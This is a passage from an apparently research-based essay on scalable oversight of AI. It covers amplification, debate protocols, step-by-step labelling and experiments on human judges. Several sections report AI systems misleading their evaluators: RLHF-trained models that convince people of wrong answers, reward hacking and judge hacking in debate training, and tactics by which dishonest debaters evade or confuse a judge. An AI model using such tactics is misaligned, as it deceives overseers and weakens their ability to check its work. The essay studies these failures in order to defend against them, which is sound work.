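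Dai suggested quantilization, which means picking at random from the best-rated fraction of candidates instead of taking the top one. If 1 per cent of candidates are misleading, an overseer who picks from the top tenth gets a misleading answer about 10 per cent of the time. The risk no longer grows with the number of candidates, but it is still ten times the risk of picking at random from all of them. The method also needs a source that produces mostly honest candidates.

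### What the ban costs

Dai questioned whether HCH could do complex tasks under the ban. Hubinger answered that this was a doubt about competitiveness, not alignment. He saw many good reasons to think HCH might be uncompetitive, and said he was sceptical only of the reasons for thinking it would be unaligned.

Dai replied that alignment is trivial if competitiveness doesn't matter, because researchers could tell everyone in HCH to answer only simple arithmetic questions. In the transit example, such a tree could add up construction costs but couldn't identify comparable past projects. It would be harmless but nearly useless, so Dai argued that calling HCH aligned is meaningless without stating a level of competitiveness.

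Hubinger called this a good point and clarified that he meant an HCH made of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to discuss HCH for a specific person rather than a specific level of ability, because nobody knows what strange things researchers might have to do to reach a given level.

The new claim is more meaningful but weaker. It compares two kinds of failure but gives no likelihood for either, and Hubinger gave no way to test it. It also leaves open what happens if a team finds its tree uncompetitive and relaxes the instructions. Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals rejects doing nothing, because it is safe but doesn't help. The overview also distinguishes whether a team can afford to train a system from whether the finished system can do the work people want. A ban on searching mainly threatens the system's ability to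 do that work.

Saunders would use imitation wherever people can split a problem and solve it without searching, and use approval only where they can't. He worried that many problems might need approval. For example, he didn't know how imitation could find better ways of splitting questions than people already use, unless it searched for ways that earned more approval. By then, Christiano and Ought had moved from imitative to approval-based amplification.

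As another fallback, Hubinger suggested training a model of HCH and then using it to judge a debate. This might give the search a better judge, but the debaters would still be looking for arguments that win.

### Ways to enforce it

A written rule is the easiest way to impose a ban, and a person can apply it to cases that its author didn't foresee. It might require overseers to compare no more than five answers, report how many they compared, and never ask an assistant for the answer that people would like most. The rule has to include the reason for the ban, because without it, asking ten colleagues and taking the best suggestion looks like ordinary diligence.

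The trained model may not follow the rule as the overseers did. If overseers never had a strong reason to break it during training, their answers fit both a model that always follows it and one that breaks it when the stakes are high. The rule also doesn't prevent searches outside the tree. A rival could use its own AI to find a harmful message that looks innocent, then submit it as a question.

Saunders suggested restrictions that don't rely on overseers' self-control and could also apply to approval-based training or debate. One is an automatic check that discards any answer outside a defined safe class. Suppose a filter removes 99 per cent of the misleading answers from the example above and wrongly removes 10 per cent of the honest ones. About one in 8,900 of the remaining answers is misleading. The best-rated of 100 is then misleading about 1 per cent of the time instead of 63 per cent,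 but with 10,000 candidates this rises to 67 per cent. The filter allows a search about ninety times as long for the same risk. The filter may be less effective if the model trains against it, because the model can learn which misleading answers pass.

A stricter option is to let debaters choose each move only from a fixed library of human-written texts, or quote once from a text that a person wrote. Debaters then can't invent new wording to manipulate the judge. A team could read every entry in a library of 1,000 moves, but a three-move debate could take a billion forms, ten times the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano felt fairly safe with. Debaters could also mislead the judge by choosing accurate quotations selectively. And if the library has no suitable reply to a new problem, the system can't give one.

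Saunders also hoped that a sceptical human judge would quickly discard anything they didn't understand, and that a model of that judge would discard anything unlike its training examples. He warned that he had not worked this out in detail and that it might fail in some obvious way. The judge would discard a correct proof that used unfamiliar mathematics, but would probably accept a report on design B that left out the river crossing, because the report would be easy to understand.

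## Instructions for overseers who judge answers

A city official can often tell which of two reports on design B is better without being able to write either. Approval-based amplification and debate both depend on overseers being able to judge answers they couldn't produce, but both methods can also reward answers that look right and are wrong. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) compare this in *Writeup* to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers.

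Researchers have tried to help judges by setting rules for the arguments they evaluate, asking them to label each step, and splitting one verdict into many smaller ones.

### Debates about physics

In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates at OpenAI between two people who understood a physics question, in front of a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes.

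At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters, and online workers rushed through judging the transcripts. The researchers then found smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections still needed a reply. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way while making claims that were each true, which left the honest debater attacking that argument instead of presenting a better one.

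The researchers responded by giving the debate a fixed form. Each round is about one claim and one objection to it. Both debaters argue their side at the same time, using two to four claims in at most 250 characters. They then object to each other's arguments. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument, and one challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The debate stops when no challenged objections remain or after a set number of rounds. The judge rules on the narrow claim in the last round, and that ruling decides the whole debate.

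The judge's instructions were roughly these:

- Decide whether the claim and objection together are more accurate and helpful than the claim alone.
- Assume that one debater is completely honest. If you find compelling evidence that a debater has lied or misled you, that debater loses.
- Accept anything that both debaters agree on.
- If the debaters conceded every objection, assume that you would probably have accepted those objections, and that there are no other obvious ones.

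Assuming that one debater is honest makes judging easier, because the judge can look for a lie instead of weighing two long cases. The assumption is false if both debaters lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that this possibility doesn't matter in theory, since honesty is the best strategy as long as judges prefer it to each dishonest strategy more than half the time. It may still matter in training, where a dishonest model might get no reward for becoming slightly more honest.

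They are also fairly sure that the last instruction is wrong. A debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better chance of succeeding, and the opponent may concede a weak objection if contesting it looks riskier than accepting it. A concession therefore gives the judge less information than the instruction implies.

### Pinning down a word

Short claims are often ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it also includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater switched to whichever meaning the honest debater wasn't attacking. Honest debaters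 couldn't reliably explain the switch to the judge in the few words they had.

The researchers added cross-examination. A debater may ask a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of their opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement being questioned. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was later attacked, so it can't choose the most convenient answer. The questioner can ask several times and show the judge any of the replies.

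Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to a claim that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks what "between" means. If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but the dishonest debater has already counted 5 among the smaller numbers. If the range starts above 5, it contains only 7, and the claim of two primes is false. Depending on the reply, the honest debater can now attack either the addition or the claim of two primes.

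An AI debater can be copied but a person can't, so for human debates the researchers proposed either replaying the debate from an earlier round whenever an answer came as a surprise, or questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds. Barnes and colleagues also worry about how cross-examination would affect training, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with other copies. They think the resulting game may have no stable best strategy.

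### What each repair changed

By the end of 2020, the researchers had found several more problems. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the problems and the repairs, which changed very different things:

| Problem | Repair | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters avoid questions | Fixed rounds that narrow to one claim | Form of the debate |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Each round also asks which answer the claims support | Form of the debate |
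| People disagree about what counts as "true" | Judges decide which answer to a question is better | Wording of the judge's task |
| Words change meaning between rounds | Cross-examination | Form of the debate |
| A debater returns to the same question forever | Debaters pay to choose the next topic | Scoring |
| Overconfident probabilities win | A score that rewards accurate probabilities | Scoring |
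| The chance that one claim is true depends on another | Debaters take earlier answers as given when they state probabilities | Form of the debate |
| Judges are inattentive or reason poorly | A screening test | Choice of judge |
| The physics question is unclear | A separate person explains what it means | Information for debaters |

The change from "true" to "better" was the only one that mainly concerned the wording of the judge's task. To pass the screening test, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave the researchers careful judges who still needed help with the physics.

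The scoring change shows how a reasonable-sounding instruction can reward dishonesty. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. A judge who later learns whether the claim is true and picks the debater whose probability was closer will choose the dishonest one 98 per cent of the time.

A logarithmic score fixes this by giving each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater scores 0.02 more than the honest one if the claim is true, but 5.3 less if it is false. On average, the honest debater scores about 0.09 more, so the scoring rule penalises overconfidence even if the judge gets no better at detecting it.

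### A mistake that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano had no fix for what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often make a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, but in which neither can find the mistake. In the transit example, suppose the estimate for design B has a thousand items, and one is badly wrong. The honest debater knows from other cities that the total is too low. When asked which item is wrong, they can only say that each has a small chance of being wrong.

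The researchers' simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X, then claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one is false could factor the number.

Debaters can use a similar trick on ordinary questions. They pick a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend each of these two claims in the same way. In the researchers' logical version, exactly one of the final claims is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Ten levels produce 1,024 claims, so a judge who checks 100 at random has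 less than a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments about the physics questions each had about thirty claims, even though less than half of each argument was written out. If all thirty claims must be right and errors are independent, a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each claim should be 74 per cent sure of the conclusion. A judge who is 96 per cent sure of each should be only 29 per cent sure. Barnes and Christiano say that the judge often needed at least 99 per cent confidence to favour the honest side, which they think is probably unreasonable.

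A reader suggested that the honest debater could make the opponent's trick the subject of the debate. The reply was that experts may recognise such a trick only by intuition, after solving many similar problems, and be unable to justify their suspicion to the judge.

Another reply in that discussion applies the problem to iterated amplification, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. If the resulting tree gives a wrong answer, people can't always tell it apart from a good tree with a right answer without unpacking the whole tree. A manual could tell overseers to ask only questions that their assistants can answer, but overseers may not know which questions those are.

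Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument if it is small enough to check, or robust enough to be wrong only when it contains many errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Asking for probabilities

Under the older rules, an honest debater who fails to find the flaw loses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to find it. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim in turn. This continues until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

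Suppose the estimator gives a subclaim a probability of 0.7, but the probabilities it then gives to the parts imply 0.9, a contradiction of 0.2. The prover gains 0.2 times that round's weight if it marked 0.7 as too low, and loses the same amount if it marked 0.7 as too high. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The weights increase each round so that an honest prover still gains overall if it catches a contradiction late. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if the estimator gives the prover's answer a high probability.

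Suppose a dishonest prover hides one false claim among ten and doesn't know which it is. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover therefore has little to gain from a flaw it can't find, and the estimator doesn't need to find it either.

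The proof requires that the honest prover can answer every subquestion in the split it uses, that the person's verdicts on the simplest claims are right, and that the argument is stable. Formally, an argument has stability ρ (smaller is better) if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

If an estimate for design B depends on ten items all being right, ρ is 10, because any one error spoils the result and the errors might never happen together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4.

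Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. Wide splits also take more computation, because the proof's limit on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim. An instruction writer would therefore want narrow splits and arguments that still hold when some of the evidence is wrong.

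An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable will lose, even if its answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an honest estimator can still win on average against a false argument, whether or not that argument is stable. The protocol gives up some true answers for safety. The guarantee applies to average rewards across many questions, so the verdict on any one question can still be wrong. Three researchers who joined later found a mistake in how the original proof defined stability, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

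In a practical trial described in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, using stronger models in place of the human judge. They report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed nothing. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

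Guan and Hou argue that small scale doesn't fully explain the failure, because training with rewards that favour honesty in theory may not produce honest behaviour. However, the proof requires a model that can answer its own subquestions, and a model this small may be unable to. They also trained the estimator directly on the stronger models' verdicts about subclaims, while the original protocol scores it on consistency until the last round. Their result is a warning about training, but it doesn't refute the proof or show how a more capable model would behave.

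### Labelling each step

A judge can also read the whole argument and label every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to difficult maths problems, and had people label each step as positive, neutral or negative.

The instructions for the main phase of labelling defined these more precisely than "right" and "wrong". A positive step had to

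- contain nothing false
- take no more than about thirty seconds to check, perhaps with a calculator or a quick web search
- fit the steps before it
- be something a smart person might reasonably try, even if it later turned out not to work.

A step was neutral if it was correct but added nothing, such as one that restated the problem or remarked that it was hard. Negative steps included false statements, gibberish, obvious dead ends and repetition that should have stopped. Labellers also had to mark a true step as negative if they needed pencil and paper to check it, because the model hadn't explained it well enough.

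Under that last rule, the system has to be clear, because these labellers were told to reject confusing claims. A judge in a debate might give such a claim the benefit of the doubt. The drawback is that the labellers would also reject a correct step that no explanation could make easy to understand.

The instructions included an example of a mistake that checking individual statements can miss. A solution to x² + x = 0 rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, then notes that if x isn't 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0. Both statements are true, but the final answer, x = −1, leaves out x = 0. Labellers had to mark that answer as negative because it was incomplete. Debate needed an extra question in every round to deal with true claims that mislead together, while these instructions dealt with them in a sentence and an example.

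In most of the work, labellers stopped at the first mistake. One problem was to find the largest number that divides both 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The labeller marked the solution's two opening remarks as neutral. The next step gave 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000, so the labeller marked it as negative and didn't need to read the rest. The team collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions in this way, or about eleven per solution.

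Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the labels, then used it to pick the best of many solutions to each new problem. The model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps at 98 per cent each would give a score of 82 per cent. The chosen solutions were right for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems.

On 234 recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, a reward model trained on labels for each step got 72.9 per cent right. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct got 63.8 per cent, and choosing the most common answer got 61.3 per cent. The two reward models had different training data, so the difference between them may not be due to the step labels alone. Step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data, although a large model supplied those labels instead of people.

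The advantage of step labels grew as the reward model compared more solutions. This is encouraging, given how quickly a misleading answer can win in the selection calculation above. But Lightman and colleagues didn't train the solution-writing model to earn higher scores, so they didn't test whether it would learn to write bad steps that look good. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presents an important safety benefit of the method, which is that it produces reasoning people endorse, but the experiment supports this much less directly than it supports the gain in accuracy.

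The team also used the labellers' time more efficiently by showing them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached the wrong answer. In the matched experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random. The method needs an answer key to identify the wrong solutions. Transit plans have no such key, so a city couldn't use this method to find the reports most likely to fool its judges.

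### One verdict in thousands of parts

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI used a different kind of instruction in *PaperBench* (2025), a test that asks an AI agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing and running its own code. "Did it reproduce the paper?" is too broad a question for graders to mark consistently, so the researchers worked with the papers' authors to break it into a tree of requirements. They kept splitting until a grader could mark each requirement as pass or fail. There are 8,316 of these pass-or-fail requirements, about 416 per paper. Each requirement has a weight, and the score for a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it.

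Each paper's tree took several weeks to write, review and revise, and an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt with it. The team therefore had a language model do the grading, and compared its marks with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, was the best value, with an F1 score of 0.83 at about $66 per attempt. F1 combines the share of the grader's passes that were correct with the share of deserved passes that it gave, and a perfect grader scores 1. If both shares were 0.83, about one in six of the grader's passes would be wrong.

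This is useful evidence that a model can apply narrow criteria that experts have already written. It doesn't show that a model could write the criteria, or that anyone could write them for work beyond the experts' understanding. PaperBench had the advantage that its questions already had published answers, and the people who found those answers could help with the marking scheme.

Averaging also hides important failures. Suppose a marking scheme for the transit report has twenty requirements with equal weight. A report on design B that leaves out the river crossing could pass the other nineteen and score 95 per cent, even though the omission is worth 0.3 billion. To prevent this, the people who write the tree would have to know about the river and either give that requirement a much larger weight or fail any report that misses it.

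### Training against the judge

A system can learn what its judges fail to notice even when their criteria are clear. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

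The models in that study are old, and their evaluators had little time. But nobody told the models to deceive anyone, so the study shows that ordinary training for approval can make a judge less reliable. Telling overseers to "check carefully" wouldn't stop training from rewarding wrong answers that pass the check.

Debate is partly meant to help the judge against such answers. In an experiment at New York University, human judges had to answer questions about stories they couldn't read. They heard either a debate or a single consultant, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers hired about half of the university's debating team to argue. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the work, reports that judges did significantly better with debate and that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Michael and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2023,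 report that judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with a consultant, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

According to the talk, this is only one kind of task. The debaters were also people, who hadn't spent thousands of rounds learning what works on one judge. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, most debate experiments have used language models as both debaters and judges. These experiments can test training against a judge on a scale impractical with people, but they can't show whether a human judge would make the same mistakes.

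One such experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used maths problems with known answers. When a single model was trained to get high ratings from a model judge, the ratings kept rising, but the model's accuracy rose briefly and then fell. When two models were trained by debating in front of the judge, ratings and accuracy rose together. The single-model result matches the danger that Wen and colleagues found with human judges, and debate reduced that danger without changing the judge's knowledge of maths.

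Debate doesn't remove the danger, though. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (July 2026) reports both more accurate proposals and judge hacking. It explains that this kind of training usually changes the debaters but not the judge, so strong debaters may find ways to exploit a weaker judge.

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* tested a simpler kind of pressure, in which a model writes several answers and keeps the one the judge favors most. The tasks were programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. When this produced answers that exploited the judge's weaknesses, adding rounds of debate reduced the problem. A fixed critic was about as useful as one that improved along with the model proposing answers. If this holds for human judges, a team might get much of the benefit by giving each judge a good critic, without training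 two debaters against each other.

A judge's existing knowledge may limit what any protocol can do. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and maths problems. Debate helped only when the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of ability. A team can't tell from this result where that level would be for a person judging a transit plan, but the result suggests that the team should test its judges on the kind of question they will face before relying on a protocol that worked elsewhere.

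### When to rewrite the instructions

Better-worded instructions helped when judges could make the right decision but didn't know what to look for. The instructions told labellers to reject an answer that left out x = 0, and told debate judges to choose the better answer when they couldn't settle what "true" meant. The marking trees in PaperBench gave judges this kind of guidance on a much larger scale, but took weeks per paper to make. For the transit reports, a manual could require judges to check that an estimate covers every part of the route.

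The wording of the judge's instructions didn't help much when the judge lacked information that the other side controlled. No advice to the judge could reveal what a debater had originally meant by "the iceberg", so the researchers needed cross-examination. A judge who understands obfuscated arguments still can't find one false claim among a thousand. Prover-estimator debate could in theory avoid this problem by changing what the debaters have to do, but it excludes some correct arguments and hasn't yet worked in a trial.

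More rounds of debate and a good critic made model judges harder to exploit, but these experiments didn't test whether they do the same for people judging highly trained systems. A team that sees approval rising should therefore check whether accuracy is rising too, using a set of questions with known answers that is kept out of training.

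## Testing the instructions on people

People who write a manual can't tell by rereading it whether strangers will follow it as intended. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue that aligning advanced AI requires resolving many uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias, and that this can only be done through experiments. *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a short version of their case, adds that such experiments shouldn't have to wait for better machine learning. Much safety research at the time used video games, robots or simple simulated worlds, but problems on the human side may appear only in realistic settings, such as a discussion about a question of values.

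People can stand in for the AI system as well as for its overseers, so a team can see where a tree of questions fails before training any model.

### Ten minutes each

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification experiments, proposed one such test on his blog (bshlgrs 2017). In "relay programming", the first player receives a hard programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the next player will receive. This continues until somebody solves the problem. Shlegeris suggested keeping a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might ask for a summary of each of three approaches, then tell a later player to read the summaries and pursue the best one. He thought some programming work would take less than twice as long as usual this way, but he doubted that any number of ten-minute players could translate a complicated sentence into good French.

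Goldhaber and Evans ran the game from September to November 2018, with help from Ought, and describe the results in *Solving math problems by relay*. The 103 volunteers shared a document for notes and an editor for code. Their problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require writing a program. One problem was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

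The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but they spread this time unevenly, and only 25 problems had more than five players. Some of the unsuccessful answers were nearly right, including one that was wrong by only 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players, who made good progress on a problem about the digits of numbers. One line of their code contained a mistake, which was still there when the last player finished because the program was too long for anyone to find it in ten minutes.

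One participant remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending a whole ten-minute turn reading. This player made the most progress when someone had left a task that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also developed habits that they could have learned from a manual at the start. They labelled their notes so others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document and writing down next steps.

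Goldhaber and Evans also cite research on how people pass on ways of using a tool. In one study, passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early. This complicates writing a manual, because overseers need the reasons behind a rule to apply it to new cases. A team could test versions of the manual with and without the reasons.

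Goldhaber didn't think the game settled much about whether people can split up hard problems, because the poor results might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and their players might have improved with practice. The players also had almost no guidance on how to divide the work, so the result is weaker evidence about how people would do with a manual.

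### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought first asked people to split tasks and produce answers. In March 2019, it switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers, partly because producing answers required extremely large trees. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new game, in which a judge had to work out what the author of an album review thought of the album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, a different judge chose between the experts' replies under the same rules.

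Ought had expected good strategies to emerge once people had rules, feedback and a reason to win. Some useful tactics appeared, but many worked only for this game or for music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, needed to concentrate on devising strategies. It gave this job to its own employees and planned to test their strategies step by step, starting with trees one layer deep. Under one strategy already tried, from Christiano and Saunders, judges were always to ask the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then follow it. This leaves the experts, one of whom is malicious, to write the instructions.

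The trees grew too large here as well. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the top-level question. Ought responded by having the experts agree to explore only one branch.

Ought (2020) reported a simpler experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

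Each judge saw only one step. Those who saw the main claim had to assume that all the subclaims were true and say how likely this made the claim, from 0 to 100 per cent. Others saw one subclaim and answered, "Given these quotes, how likely is the subclaim to be true?" At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments.

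Judges who saw only the claim, without evidence, did no better than chance. With the full argument split into steps, the best scoring rule accepted ten true claims and one false one, but it also rejected fourteen true claims. The researchers chose that rule after seeing the results, and other rules did much worse. Each rule ranked the judgments of a step from lowest to highest, picked one at a fixed position, and passed the step if that judgment was above a threshold:

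| Judgment used | Threshold | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, close to the most doubtful judge | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th percentile, the middle judge | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

A rule that rejected everything would have been right 51 per cent of the time. The experiment also couldn't show that splitting an argument into several steps worked better than judging the quotations in one step, and amplification depends on deeper trees doing better than shallower ones.

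Judges disagreed widely about the same step, which Ought took as a sign that the task was "insufficiently clear". But the failures had several causes. Nine false claims passed under the rule in the middle row of the table, and in eight of them the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None showed that the political statement excited the reviewer, who was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history.

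Better instructions could tell judges to look for such gaps. They couldn't have helped the second expert, who had seen the problem but could reply only with quotations, and no quotation showed that something was missing. Helping that expert would require changing the rules. Of the twelve true claims that failed, eight failed largely because the experts who built the arguments made mistakes, which no advice to judges would prevent. Ought proposed remedies for each kind of failure but hadn't yet tried them.

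### Why groups get stuck

Alignment researcher John Wentworth is pessimistic about results like these. He thinks credit assignment, or working out which contributions led to a good or bad result, is a major limit on what groups can do. He also thinks existing organisations provide much more evidence about splitting problems than a few experiments can. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some work well. But an alignment method would have to split every part of a very large problem, and a single part that people can't split could ruin the rest.

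Wei Dai replied that people in ordinary organisations have a reason to claim credit they don't deserve. He asked why the same trouble should appear in HCH, where copies of one person would share the same goals and labour would be free and unlimited. Wentworth answered that, in his experience, start-ups of about twenty people had plenty of coordination problems even though colleagues mostly wanted the same thing. He added that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, and that copies of people would too.

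Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then put a price on risk, one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and the negotiations mostly stopped. They had lacked an easy way to tell each other what an action would cost. The relay bug looks like the same kind of problem. The players had no obvious reason to mislead each other, yet 41 of them couldn't trace a wrong result to one line.

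Another reply was that human groups spend too little effort on organising themselves. HCH could devote 90 or even 99 per cent of its work to checking, training and incentives, which is more than most human projects could spare. Wentworth objected that HCH would have to do this work itself, and that it seems about as hard as alignment. Others doubted that small experiments could ever settle the question. They argued that Ought chose tests whose success would support a case for safety, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success would have been.

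Dai's reply shows that human organisations are an imperfect model for HCH, but it doesn't explain why honest volunteers got stuck. A test could distinguish between the two explanations by giving some groups a manual for delegating work and giving others only more people.

### Clear wording and its limits

Researchers who hire people online have tested written instructions more directly. *Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017) tested eight versions of the instructions for one task on Mechanical Turk. Workers had to find information in a picture and enter it in a required form, including a shortened web address. One version broke seven common rules for good instructions, and each of the others followed one of them. Fifteen workers completed each version.

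No version was significantly more accurate than the one that broke every rule. The version that named the tools to use was 30 percentage points more accurate, but with so few workers, a difference had to exceed 32 points to be significant. That version and the one with examples were significantly better than a version that only made sure workers could answer each question independently of the others. Many workers had failed to shorten the web address, and both the tools and the examples helped with that step.

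More detail also had a drawback. The version that explained what would count as acceptable work had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91. The share of viewers who accepted the task was 45 percentage points lower with this version than with the one that broke every rule, and Wu and Quinn suspect that the length put people off. Overseers under contract can skim a long manual, even though they can't turn it down so easily.

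*A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) examined 56 language tasks on Mechanical Turk during one week in August 2021. It found faulty instructions in 15 of them. In 12 of those, the instructions were incomplete, for example because they explained some categories but not others. The survey did not measure how much these faults changed the answers.

Adding a definition doesn't always help. Reiter's *Human eval* describes attempts to repeat earlier studies in which people rated computer-written text. In one, a system had defined "etchplain" as "see etchplain", and raters disagreed about whether this was fluent. They had seen examples of fluent text, but none like this. A second team gave its raters a better definition of fluency, but it made little difference. In a third study, people had to count redundancies, and it wasn't clear whether a phrase that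 appeared twice counted as one, two or three. "Corrigible" is much harder to define than "fluent" or "redundant", so a manual for overseers probably needs many borderline cases along with its definitions.

### Slips, shared mistakes and careless overseers

Ought found that even skilled, well-trained participants sometimes misread a question or chose the wrong answer by accident. It began giving the same subtask to several people and having them vote, the remedy already described for chance failures in a tree. If three overseers each err independently with probability p on a yes-or-no question, the chance of a wrong majority is 3p² − 2p³. When p is 0.05, this is about 0.7 per cent, so tripling the labour cuts errors to about a seventh.

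The vote doesn't protect against a fault in instructions that all three overseers have read, just as it doesn't protect against an attack that persuades every copy. If the manual doesn't mention river crossings, three people who follow it carefully may all approve the same low estimate for design B. In the table below, each overseer still errs 5 per cent of the time, but the manual causes some or all of those errors, and all three overseers make those errors on the same questions.

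| Questions on which the manual misleads everyone | Errors with three overseers | Errors with nine overseers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Adding overseers corrects individual slips but not mistakes in the manual. The overseers agree perfectly on questions where the manual is wrong, so a team that measures only agreement could mistake its most misleading instructions for its clearest ones. Ought's judges shared a bias of this kind. On most steps, their average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the experts thought the claim was false, so averaging would have let more false claims through. A team could look for shared mistakes by having two groups write separate manuals and comparing the answers that each manual produces.

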